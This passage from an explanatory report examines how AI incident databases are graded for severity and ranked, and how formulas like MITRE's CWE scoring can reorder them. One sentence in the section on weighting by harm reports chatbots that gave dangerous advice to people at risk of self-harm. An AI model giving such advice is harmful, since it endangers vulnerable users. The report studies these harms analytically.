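1. In the first call, the model read the raw reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and assigned the MIT categories.
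2. In the second, it graded the severity of each harm from the structured list alone.

Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the news articles had contributed to wrong grades. The model also wrote a short justification for every decision so people could trace its mistakes.

The harm categories are based on CSET's harm taxonomy, which is separate from its six mechanisms. The taxonomy distinguishes tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Mylius took ten categories from it. Five cover physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover loss of privacy, violations of human or civil rights, differential treatment, harm to democratic norms, and toxic or malicious content. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm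 (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13. Each category uses the usual five levels.

The overdose would get a grade for the girl's physical injury and perhaps another for her father's distress. The remaining categories would be graded Negligible. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* also uses that grade when no harm of a given type was reported, so an injury that the journalists didn't mention gets the same grade as no injury.

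One category can also have several grades. In the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues used, each of the ten original categories had separate grades for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the description. This gives 30 grades per incident and 44,940 in all. Before ranking anything, an analyst has to decide whether inferred harm should count as much as reported harm.

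AIM also grades severity. When an event enters the database, a language model grades it from the top three articles about it. If a crash victim died two weeks later, the original grade might stay the same, and the news of the death could appear as a second incident.

### How accurate the grades are

In April 2025 Mylius reported spot checks suggesting that about 20% of incidents had a severity grade that differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale. A few grades were further off, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Errors were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, and Mylius advised readers to treat any trends as illustrative.

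The tracker's developers now say that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. Some of the evidence is already public in a pilot study described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce consensus labels. Several of the eight language models tested agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

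The reviewers had not agreed very well on severity. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if most grades are the same. Most harm categories do not apply to most incidents, so 0.31 may understate how well the reviewers agreed. But if they did often disagree, matching their grades is only a modest achievement.

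The comparison also favours the models. The two reviewers formed the consensus themselves, so each would probably have agreed with it more closely than with the other reviewer. A model can therefore beat the human baseline and still be further from the consensus than either reviewer was. Ten incidents are also too few to settle the matter. The initiative plans a larger study, and according to the tracker's home page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, no systematic validation is complete yet.

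People also disagree about other features of incidents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators and a language model followed the same instructions to label how organisations had responded to AI failures in 300 records. The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. CSET's team wrote and repeatedly revised definitions and examples for its harm taxonomy, which reduced but did not eliminate the variation between annotators. *Lessons for Editors* attributes the variation partly to the annotators' different cultures and personal experiences.

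The effect of grading errors on a ranking depends on whether they are random or consistent. Random errors partly cancel out over the hundreds of incidents in a large domain, though much less in socioeconomic and environmental harms, which had only 24. A consistent error remains however many incidents the database holds. For example, if a model always graded civil-rights violations one point too low, discrimination would rank too low. The MIT team also notes that language models can bunch their grades in a narrow part of the scale, which would make severe types of failure look more like mild ones.

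The choice of model also affects how consistent the classifications are. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. The initiative intends to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions, which could move a type of failure up or down the ranking without any new incidents.

### A 3 for money and a 3 for rights

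Even perfectly accurate grades would not be enough to produce a single ranking. The tracker's grades are meant to compare harms of the same kind, such as one financial loss with another or one privacy violation with another. Mylius states that the tracker does not "assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". Anyone ranking fraud against discrimination needs to know whether a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for differential treatment, and the grades do not show that.

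A related scale shows what an answer might look like. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presents the levels that MIT gave to experts who were forecasting AI risks. MIT adapted them from the work of CSET and Mylius, and they put different harms side by side:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
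| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisational |

On this scale, a $2 million fraud and a crash that kills 60 people are both graded 3. The girl's two nights in hospital are graded 2 at most, the same as a $20,000 scam. Many people would reject at least one of these comparisons. Incident data can't resolve such disagreements, because they are about how much different harms matter.

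An analyst could avoid comparing different kinds of harm by publishing a separate ranking for each of the 13 harm categories. Fraud might then rank first for financial loss and discrimination first for differential treatment, but a company with the budget to tackle only one of them would still have to compare them.

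## How the formula decides the order

A harm-weighted ranking combines how often each type of failure occurs with how severe its incidents are. Several reasonable formulas can combine the two, and they can put different types first even when the counts and severity grades are the same.

### One set of incidents, three different leaders

Suppose a database contains three types of failure. Type A has 100 incidents at severity level 2, type B has 20 at level 3, and type C has two at level 4.

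The simplest method is to add up the grades. A gets 100 × 2 = 200 points, B gets 60 and C gets 8, so A comes first.

A second analyst thinks a level-4 incident is much more than twice as bad as a level-2 incident, and values a level-2 incident at $100,000, a level-3 incident at $10 million and a level-4 incident at $1 billion. All three figures fall within the bands for financial loss on the scale MIT gave its forecasters. The totals are now $10 million for A, $200 million for B and $2 billion for C. This reverses the order, putting C first and A last.

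A third analyst rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying them. This method, called min-max normalisation, subtracts the lowest value in the data from each value, then divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. B's frequency becomes (20 − 2) / (100 − 2), or 0.184, and its severity becomes (3 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. Multiplying these together and then by 100 gives 9.2. B ranks first because A has the lowest severity and C has the lowest frequency, and a measure rescaled to 0 makes the whole score 0.

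| Type | Incidents | Severity level | Sum of grades | Value in money | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | **200** | $10 million | 0 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 60 | $200 million | **9.2** |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | **$2 billion** | 0 |

Another weakness of the third method is that each score depends on what else is in the database. If an editor adds one trivial incident, at level 1, of a new type D, the lowest frequency and the lowest severity are then both 1. A's score rises from 0 to 33.3 and B's rises only to 12.8, so A overtakes B even though the data for A and B haven't changed.

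### The CWE Top 25

The American non-profit MITRE uses a formula much like the third one to produce the CWE Top 25, its annual list of the most dangerous types of software weakness. MITRE documents the method in unusual detail. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of more than 900 kinds of mistake that can make software insecure.

The raw material is a set of CVE Records, each of which describes one publicly known vulnerability. Most records name the type of weakness that caused the vulnerability. They also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula for each type of weakness:

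**Score = Fr × Sv × 100**

- **Fr**, the frequency term, is (the number of records for this type − the lowest number for any type) / (the highest number − the lowest number).
- **Sv**, the severity term, is (the average CVSS score of this type's records − the lowest CVSS score) / (the highest CVSS score − the lowest CVSS score).

The 2025 list used 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE used the same scoring formula as in its *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2023) but changed how it counts records. In earlier years it moved each record to the nearest match in a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but in 2025 it kept the more precise labels. "Improper privilege management" had 219 records under its own label and would have had 633 if MITRE had still counted its subtypes' records too. It fell off the list, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) says the larger number would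 probably have kept it on.

### Why severity hardly mattered

*Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) found that in practice MITRE's formula ranked weaknesses almost entirely by frequency, although it seems to give frequency and severity equal weight. The researchers applied the formula to the vulnerabilities published in 2019, which involved 124 types of weakness. They made top lists of every possible length and compared them with lists based on frequency alone and on severity alone. The formula's lists never differed from the frequency lists by more than three entries, but they differed from the severity lists by as many as 23. The formula's top 20 contained exactly the 20 most common weaknesses and only one of the ten most severe. Its scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency and at most 0.25 with severity.

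The formula multiplies frequency by average severity, so the one that varies more in proportion largely decides the order. A few weaknesses have over a thousand records each and most have very few, so the frequency term can be hundreds of times larger for one weakness than for another. Average severities are much closer together. In the 2019 data, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a web page that other people visit, had 1,571 records and an average severity of 5.83. Deserialization of untrusted data, which can let an attacker take over a machine, had 83 records and an average severity of 9.01. Deserialization was about one and a half times as severe, but cross-site scripting was 19 times as common and so scored far higher.

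A smaller problem made this worse. The formula compares a weakness's average severity with the highest and lowest scores of individual vulnerabilities. Averages are less extreme than individual scores, so the severity term ran from 0.28 to 0.97 when it should have run from 0 to 1.

Galhardo and colleagues proposed a replacement that takes the logarithm of the frequency twice:

**Score = [ln(ln N) / ln(ln N_max)] × S′ × 100**

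N is the number of records for a type of weakness, N_max is the largest number for any type, and S′ is the type's average severity, rescaled so that the mildest type gets 0 and the most severe gets 1. Types with only one or two records score 0. The double logarithm shrinks the 19-fold gap in records between the two flaws above to a factor of about 1.3, so a difference in severity can change which one ranks higher. The new scores correlated with both frequency (0.55 to 0.86) and severity (0.66 to 0.96).

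The resulting list looked very different from MITRE's:

| Weakness | Place on MITRE's 2019 list | Place on the NIST team's list |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2 | Not in the top 20 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 | 15 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 1 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 3 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 23 | 2 |

Only part of this movement comes from the formula. The NIST team also ranked broad and specific weaknesses separately (the table shows the specific ones) and counted records differently.

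The double logarithm is hard to defend as a measure of total harm. If every incident does the same damage, 100 incidents do 100 times as much damage as one, but the formula shrinks this difference and so understates the harm from common failures. The researchers chose it because it spreads frequency out in much the same way as severity, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth about how to combine the two. For AI incidents, stretching the severity scale would probably work better. CVSS scores stop at 10, so even a critical flaw counts only a few times as much as a moderate one, whereas AI incidents range from a rude answer to a fatal crash.

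The replacement also still gives some types a score of 0. In the three-type example, it gives B a 36 and the other two a 0. This hardly matters when ranking 124 weaknesses to find the top 20. But if someone ranked the seven MIT domains, MITRE's formula would always give a 0 to the rarest domain, and the replacement would always give a 0 to the domain with the lowest average severity, however much harm either had done.

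MITRE accepted the criticism. Its *Supplemental Details* (2022) reports that the team tried an experimental version of the replacement and that the critique "seems to apply" to that year's list too. Cross-site scripting ranked second in 2022 even though it had the lowest average severity of any weakness listed. MITRE added that the method favours coding slips over design flaws, because one web application can contain many cross-site scripting flaws but only one weak login system. MITRE expected to make major changes the following year, but it has kept the formula. Cross-site scripting ranked first in 2025.

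### Leaving out rare weaknesses

MITRE deliberately leaves rare weaknesses off the list. It reasons that if developers are not making a particular mistake, there is no need to draw attention to it, however serious the consequences would be. This makes sense for a list meant to teach programmers which habits to avoid.

It makes less sense for a ranking of harm. Type C has only two incidents, but it accounts for 90% of the losses in the money version of the example, and real AI losses may be similarly concentrated in a few extreme events. A low count can also mean that cases are being missed. MITRE points out that researchers and their tools are very good at finding some weaknesses and poor at finding others, which makes the hard-to-find ones look rarer than they are.

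The ranking also depends on which events go into the formula. Most CVE Records describe flaws that attackers could exploit, so they are more like hazards than incidents. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applied the same formula to 182 of these. Operating-system command injection rose from ninth place on the main list to first, and cross-site scripting fell from first to tenth. The weaknesses in second, third and fourth place on the main list did not make the top ten. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, seven of the 25 had no known exploited flaws in the period. Attacks that use some of these weaknesses may be harder to detect. For example, a defender's traffic monitoring may miss an attack that starts by tricking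 someone outside the network into clicking a link. Even so, a ranking of AI risks that mixed hazards with incidents could be misleading in the same way.

### Why severity grades do not add up

The five severity levels form an ordinal scale, so they have an order but no fixed distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives places in a sports event as an example. A runner in fourth place finished behind the runner in second but did not necessarily take twice as long, so adding or multiplying places gives no information about the runners' times.

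Adding severity grades has the same problem. On the MIT forecasting scale, a $20,000 scam gets a 2 and a $1 billion loss gets a 4, so an analyst who adds the grades treats two such scams as equal to the billion-dollar loss.

The analyst could instead number the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would keep them in the same order. Hillson (2019), in *Scoring schemes for prioritising project risk*, presents a scheme for project managers in which the impact score doubles at each level. He says that no rule requires doubling and that the score could equally rise in steps of three or ten. In the three-type example, the size of the step decides which type comes first. The table counts a level-2 incident as one unit of harm:

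| Each level is worth | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the one below | 100 | 40 | 8 | A |
| 3 times | 100 | 60 | 18 | A |
| 7 times | 100 | 140 | 98 | B |
| 10 times | 100 | 200 | 200 | B and C tie |
| 100 times | 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 | C |

A leads if the step is smaller than 5, B leads if it is between 5 and 10, and C leads if it is larger than 10. We cannot determine from the grades which of these is right.

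Many organisations also grade frequency and multiply the two grades, often with the help of a risk matrix, a table with frequency on one side and severity on the other. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car gets a 2 for impact and a 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. The plane gets a 4 and a 1, for a score of 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which is a slip, but the plane leaks more either way.)

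The best-known critique of these tables, Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The results can be worse than random when more severe hazards tend to be rarer.

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as "high", and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is high on one measure, so the matrix rates it as a medium risk. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it as low. But multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.035 for the first hazard and 0.14 for the second, so the second risk is four times as large. Under these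 assumptions, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low.

Risk matrices may work better on real data than Cox's argument suggests. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as the argument requires. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, and the researchers found reversals only after they added invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. However, the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which may be acceptable for sorting hazards into a few groups but is too imprecise for a ranked list.

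Vatanpour and colleagues also quote a warning from an international standard on risk assessment that users of a matrix cannot say how many low risks equal one medium risk. Any harm-weighted ranking has to make this kind of comparison, so it needs more than ordinal grades.

Carmakers used to rate each possible defect from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. Quality Digest describes two defects that both score 240, one from 10 × 8 × 3 and the other from 3 × 8 × 10. The first can kill a customer, while the second is a minor annoyance at worst. To deal with this, the old method had a special rule that any defect with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention. The industry's newer manual replaces the multiplication with a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International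 (2021) added this approach to its own standard. A publisher of AI rankings could similarly place every type of failure that has killed people above those that have not. This would avoid misleading multiplication, but a type of failure that had killed one person would rank above fraud of any scale.

### Common units of harm

To add up different harms, an analyst needs a unit of fixed size. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* states that a single matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage and financial losses if the user can express them in common terms, such as money. Health researchers and criminologists have developed two other units.

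A **disability-adjusted life year (DALY)** is the loss of one year of healthy life. For a death, researchers count the years the person could otherwise have expected to live. For an illness or injury, they multiply how long it lasts by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The weights come largely from surveys in which people read descriptions of two patients and say which one is healthier.

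If the girl's overdose had a weight of 0.2, her two days in hospital would count as 0.4 days of healthy life lost, or about 0.001 DALYs. If she had died with 80 years ahead of her, the loss would have been 80 DALYs, more than 70,000 times as much. A scheme that numbers its levels from 1 to 5 cannot express a difference that large.

DALYs would work well for medical errors and car crashes if the incident reports gave the victims' ages and injuries. Privacy loss is harder to measure in DALYs, because a chatbot's leak of medical records would count only for the illness it caused, such as anxiety. Researchers would have to follow up with the victims to learn how many became ill and for how long, which news articles rarely report. The total would still leave out people who stayed healthy but lost control over who could read their records. To include them, researchers would need new surveys on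 how much illness is as bad as a given loss of privacy, and the unit would then measure more than health.

**The Cambridge Crime Harm Index.** Police statistics traditionally count a murder and a shoplifting offence as one crime each. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, by Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, proposed weighting each crime by the prison sentence that official guidelines recommend as a starting point. To get the total harm, an analyst multiplies the number of crimes of each type by the recommended sentence in days and adds up the results. The first version for England and Wales scored around 700 offences. The starting point for homicide is 15 years, so each one counts for 5,475 days, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*. The index uses starting points because the sentences judges impose depend heavily on the offender's criminal record. It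 also converts community service into days.

Lawrence Sherman told the University of Cambridge that any new measure of crime should pass tests of cost, reliability and democracy, where democracy means reflecting the will of the people. The index does fairly well on all three. Anyone can look up the weights, which come from a public body, so the analyst does not have to invent them.

A crime harm index could probably score AI-assisted fraud or blackmail today, since the crime is the same whether or not the criminal used AI. Newer offences are harder to score. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the crime harm index?* explains that offences under the UK's Online Safety Act had no sentencing guidelines, so the index used weights from "near" offences.

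Many AI harms are not crimes. A company that mishandles personal data usually faces a fine or a claim for damages, not a prison sentence. To include privacy loss, the index would need an agreed way to convert these penalties into days in prison, and a rule for whether a leak that affects a million people counts as one offence or a million. An accident such as the overdose might have no score, even if the girl had died.

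### What a ranking should publish

Any formula for ranking risks relies on judgements, but a publisher can show readers how much those judgements affect the order. It can start by printing the weights beside the number of incidents at each severity level. A reader who thinks a level-4 incident should count as much as 50 level-3 incidents, rather than 100, can then recalculate the ranking.

The weights should be ranges where the evidence gives only a range. Applied to the three types, the financial bands of the MIT forecasting scale give:

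| Type | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $100 million |
| B | $20 million | $2 billion |
| C | $200 million | $200 billion |

A cannot come first, because its highest total is below C's lowest. C is probably worse than B, but their ranges overlap, so B could rank first if its losses were near the top of their band and C's were near the bottom. The publisher should therefore present C's place above B as likely.

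Third, the publisher should report how often the order changes when the weights do. It could recalculate the ranking with every step size from 2 to 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale so that going from 2 to 4 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. A would come first in 23% of the runs, B in 18% and C in 59%. Publishing these percentages is much more informative than publishing only that C ranks first.

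For a longer list, the publisher can also report how similar the orders are overall. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (Mell and Gueye, 2020) compares lists of software weaknesses using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs change places between two orders. Tau is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, as with the summed grades and the money values above. The paper found that different weaknesses ranked highest under different metrics.

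Small changes in the data can affect the order as much as the weights do. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* warns that the ranks in its list of exploited weaknesses are highly sensitive, and that below tenth place a single record can change the order. The weakness in eleventh place had only four records. MITRE therefore stopped the list at ten, and a publisher of AI rankings could likewise end its list where a single record would start to change the order.

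Publishers should also warn readers against using a ranking of harms as a spending plan. Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list until the money runs out does not reduce risk the most when the uncertain benefits of different measures are correlated. For example, two fraud filters that use the same voice-detection software could both fail against a new cloning tool. A company that can fund two measures might do better to buy one of the filters and spend the rest on a problem lower on the list.

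## What rankings built from AI incidents have found

Deliberate misuse of AI is in the top three of all the main rankings built from AI incidents, and unreliable systems usually rank close to it. All of these rankings count incidents without weighting them by harm, so a fatal crash counts the same as an embarrassing chatbot answer.

### Rankings of the AI Incident Database

The MIT AI Incident Tracker now covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The largest domain is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. The initiative says the vast majority of the malicious incidents belong to the subdomain "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation".

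In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents and system failures for 22%. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were in the fraud subdomain, or about 27% of the whole database. The tracker's commentary on the current data gives no percentages for the domains.

The subdomain's definition on the AI Incident Database's site covers any use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, and its examples include plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating or sexual images. The count for fraud can therefore include cases not usually called fraud, such as a student handing in a chatbot's essay or a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate.

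In an older classification by Mylius, still on the database's site, the largest category was not fraud but "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that a system fails to work reliably. It had 253 of the 988 incidents, while fraud had 193, unfair discrimination 115, false or misleading information 105, and disinformation and surveillance 84. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud's share of each year's incidents rose from 2021 to 2025, while the share for lack of capability fell.

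Deepfakes account for much of this change. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incidents before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. A ranking therefore depends heavily on the period it covers. Malicious actors caused 35% of incidents over the database's history but 57% of those in 2025.

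The choice of classifier can also change which risk ranks first. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the 869 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025 into the same seven domains. Discrimination and toxicity came first with 27%, followed by system failures with 24% and malicious actors with 22%. Mylius's classification had the reverse order, with malicious actors at 29%, system failures at 26% and discrimination and toxicity at 22%. New incidents cannot explain all of the difference. The catalog's 27% implies about 235 incidents of discrimination and toxicity, but Mylius's larger set contained only 219, so the two classifiers must have classified some of the same incidents differently.

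### Other collections

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, assembled a much larger collection of 54,386 incidents from 264,776 news reports. Their software compares pairs of reports and adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. When they tried a looser rule that let matches chain together, more than 260,000 reports were grouped as one incident. The strict rule can split one incident into several. In a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476, so RiskNet probably counts some events more than once.

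Lack of capability or robustness is the largest subdomain in RiskNet, at 19.8%. The subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is second at 18.2%, followed by fraud at 11.8% and false or misleading information at 11.1%. Security flaws in AI systems account for 9.1% and privacy loss for 5.9%. These figures are approximate, because the model that assigned the subdomains had an F1 score of only 0.58. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. With this much labelling error, the small gap between fraud and false information is little reason to rank one above the other.

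Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, asked what had gone wrong in each case. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository, and two of the researchers classified them by hand. An incident could have several causes, or "failure modes". The most common were:

- malicious use, in 198 incidents
- problematic collection or use of data, such as scraping personal information from the internet without consent, in 86
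- undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as replacing human artists' work with AI images, in 80
- hallucination, when a system presents false information as fact, in 56

Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a pornographic deepfake or a company that lost money to a scammer using an AI clone of an executive. Harm to users and developers most often came from hallucination. Making chatbots more accurate would therefore mainly protect their users and do little for the larger group of victims.

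By contrast, an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since a fake video usually hurts someone other than the person who made it. But Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

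The causes look different again when the victims are children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned a primary failure mode to each of 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The largest group, with 398 incidents, was violation of contextual norms, which covers systems that break expectations about safety, consent or age in the settings where people use them. For example, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Malicious use came second with 228 incidents, followed by failure to comply with laws or rules with 227. Overreliance and misleadingly human-like design had 146, general unreliability 128 and hallucination only 47.

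Jiao and colleagues also ranked the harms to individual children. Harm to dignity and identity came first with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualisation and 131 sexual exploitation. Psychological harm had 409, and harm to physical health had 85. The researchers warn that the ranking reflects what gets reported. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, builds up in private and rarely produces an event that a journalist can write about.

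### The orders side by side

| Ranking | Incidents | Categories | Order | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker, current | 1,600 | MIT domains | Malicious actors, system failures | Count |
| MIT tracker, earlier version | About 1,200 | MIT domains | Malicious actors 35%, system failures 22% | Count |
| Mylius's classification on the AIID site | 988 | MIT subdomains | Lack of capability 26%, fraud 20%, discrimination 12%, false information 11% | Count |
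| Rao and colleagues | 869 | MIT domains | Discrimination and toxicity 27%, system failures 24%, malicious actors 22%, misinformation 13% | Count |
| RiskNet | 54,386 | MIT subdomains | Lack of capability 20%, cyberattacks and weapons 18%, fraud 12%, false information 11% | Count |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Failure modes | Malicious use 40%, data collection 17%, undisclosed use 16%, hallucination 11% | Count |
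| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, children only | Failure modes | Contextual norms 30%, malicious use 17%, breaking rules 17%, overreliance and human-like design 11% | Count |

Malicious use is near the top of every list. Unreliable systems come first or second in every list that uses MIT's categories. They seem to matter less in Li and colleagues' list, which splits technical failures into hallucination and four other failure modes. Combined, these five appeared in 118 incidents and would rank second, ahead of data collection.

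False information is the most stable category, in fourth place in four of the lists, if hallucination counts as its equivalent.

The position of cyberattacks varies the most between rankings. They share second place in RiskNet with weapons, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that most malicious incidents of the last three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues do not explain their high figure, but it may partly reflect their sources. About two thirds of their reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, while the AIID relies mainly on the English-language press. RiskNet also includes potential harm, so a story about a dangerous new weapon could qualify before anyone had used the weapon. The weak classifier may also have added errors.

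Cyberattacks could soon rank higher elsewhere too, given the sharp rise in recorded attacks in 2026.

Discrimination has fallen in the rankings mainly because other incidents have multiplied. Its rank also depends on how broadly the category is defined. Rao and colleagues' leading domain combines discrimination with toxic content. Within that domain, the MIT initiative has found that toxic content has grown since 2020 while unfair discrimination has shrunk. RiskNet ranks the two separately, and neither is among its six largest subdomains.

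Li and colleagues rank problems with data second, but privacy loss is only sixth in RiskNet. Li and colleagues' category is broader, since it includes disputes over using copyrighted work to train AI.

The leading category in the study of children has almost the same name as one of Li and colleagues' failure modes, but a different meaning. Jiao and colleagues use the name for putting an AI system in an unsuitable setting. Li and colleagues use "failure to comply with contextual norms", which has 36 incidents, for systems that disappoint their users, for example by producing gibberish. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that failures to comply with contextual norms are more common among children. Jiao and colleagues' coders also had trouble telling norm violations from rule-breaking, and improper use from malicious use, so the order of the leading failure modes is provisional.

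### Would weighting by harm change the order?

None of the seven rankings weights incidents by harm. Li and colleagues considered severity only when an incident involved more than two types of harm, in which case they recorded the two worst. RiskNet's "risk level" for each incident follows the EU AI Act's four tiers, so it does not measure how much damage the incident did.

The MIT tracker comes closest to a harm-weighted ranking. Visitors to its site can select the incidents with a severity grade of 4 or 5 in any harm category and see each subdomain's share of them by year. The initiative presents these shares in an interactive chart but does not rank the subdomains. A ranking based on the chart would still be a count of incidents, because a severe incident and a catastrophic one would count equally. It would also depend on severity grades, on which the initiative's two expert reviewers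 reached only "fair" agreement.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, over the past five years, malicious actors have accounted for a growing share of the incidents that caused moderate or severe harm in several categories at once. This suggests that misuse would still rank high by harm, although its share may not be the largest. Environmental harm would almost certainly stay near the bottom, since the initiative found only one incident graded above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

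Violent and unsafe content might rank higher by severity than by number of incidents. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 37 such incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025. They were less common than other kinds, but Cybernews considered them the most severe. Some involved chatbots that gave dangerous advice to people at risk of self-harm.

A small difference in average severity could change which type of incident ranks first. The earlier version of the tracker had 329 fraud incidents and about 270 system failures (calculated from its percentages). If the average system failure did more than 1.2 times as much harm as the average fraud, system failures would rank above fraud. A difference of this size is plausible, because system failures include crashes by self-driving cars and fraud includes plagiarised essays. But the average fraud could also be more harmful, because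 some deepfake scams have cost companies large sums. The published counts are not enough to determine which type has done more harm.

### Do catalogues neglect fraud?

The best evidence that incident data can correct a catalogue of risks comes from Rao and colleagues, who compared incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write about. For developers, they used model cards, the documents on the hosting site Hugging Face that describe what an AI model does and where it may fail. They collected 461,181 cards in July 2024, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the standard template blank. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. For researchers, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then listed 967 risks.

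Malicious use accounted for 4% of the developers' mentions, 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of the incidents. Fraud and manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook harms that depend on how people use AI. According to Thompson, the experts MIT surveyed did not put fraud among their top three risks either, though MIT asked them about severe harm in the next five years.

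The gap is large for developers, but model cards may not be a fair test of what they know. A card describes one model, and its developer can measure the model's errors much more easily than predict what a criminal will do with it. Developers also copy from each other. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections, and the comparison counts repeated mentions, so a few popular texts strongly influence the percentages. Some cards hint at misuse. One lists the risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which would matter to a fraudster but gives the reader no idea what to guard against. Developers now mention malicious use more often, and its share rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024.

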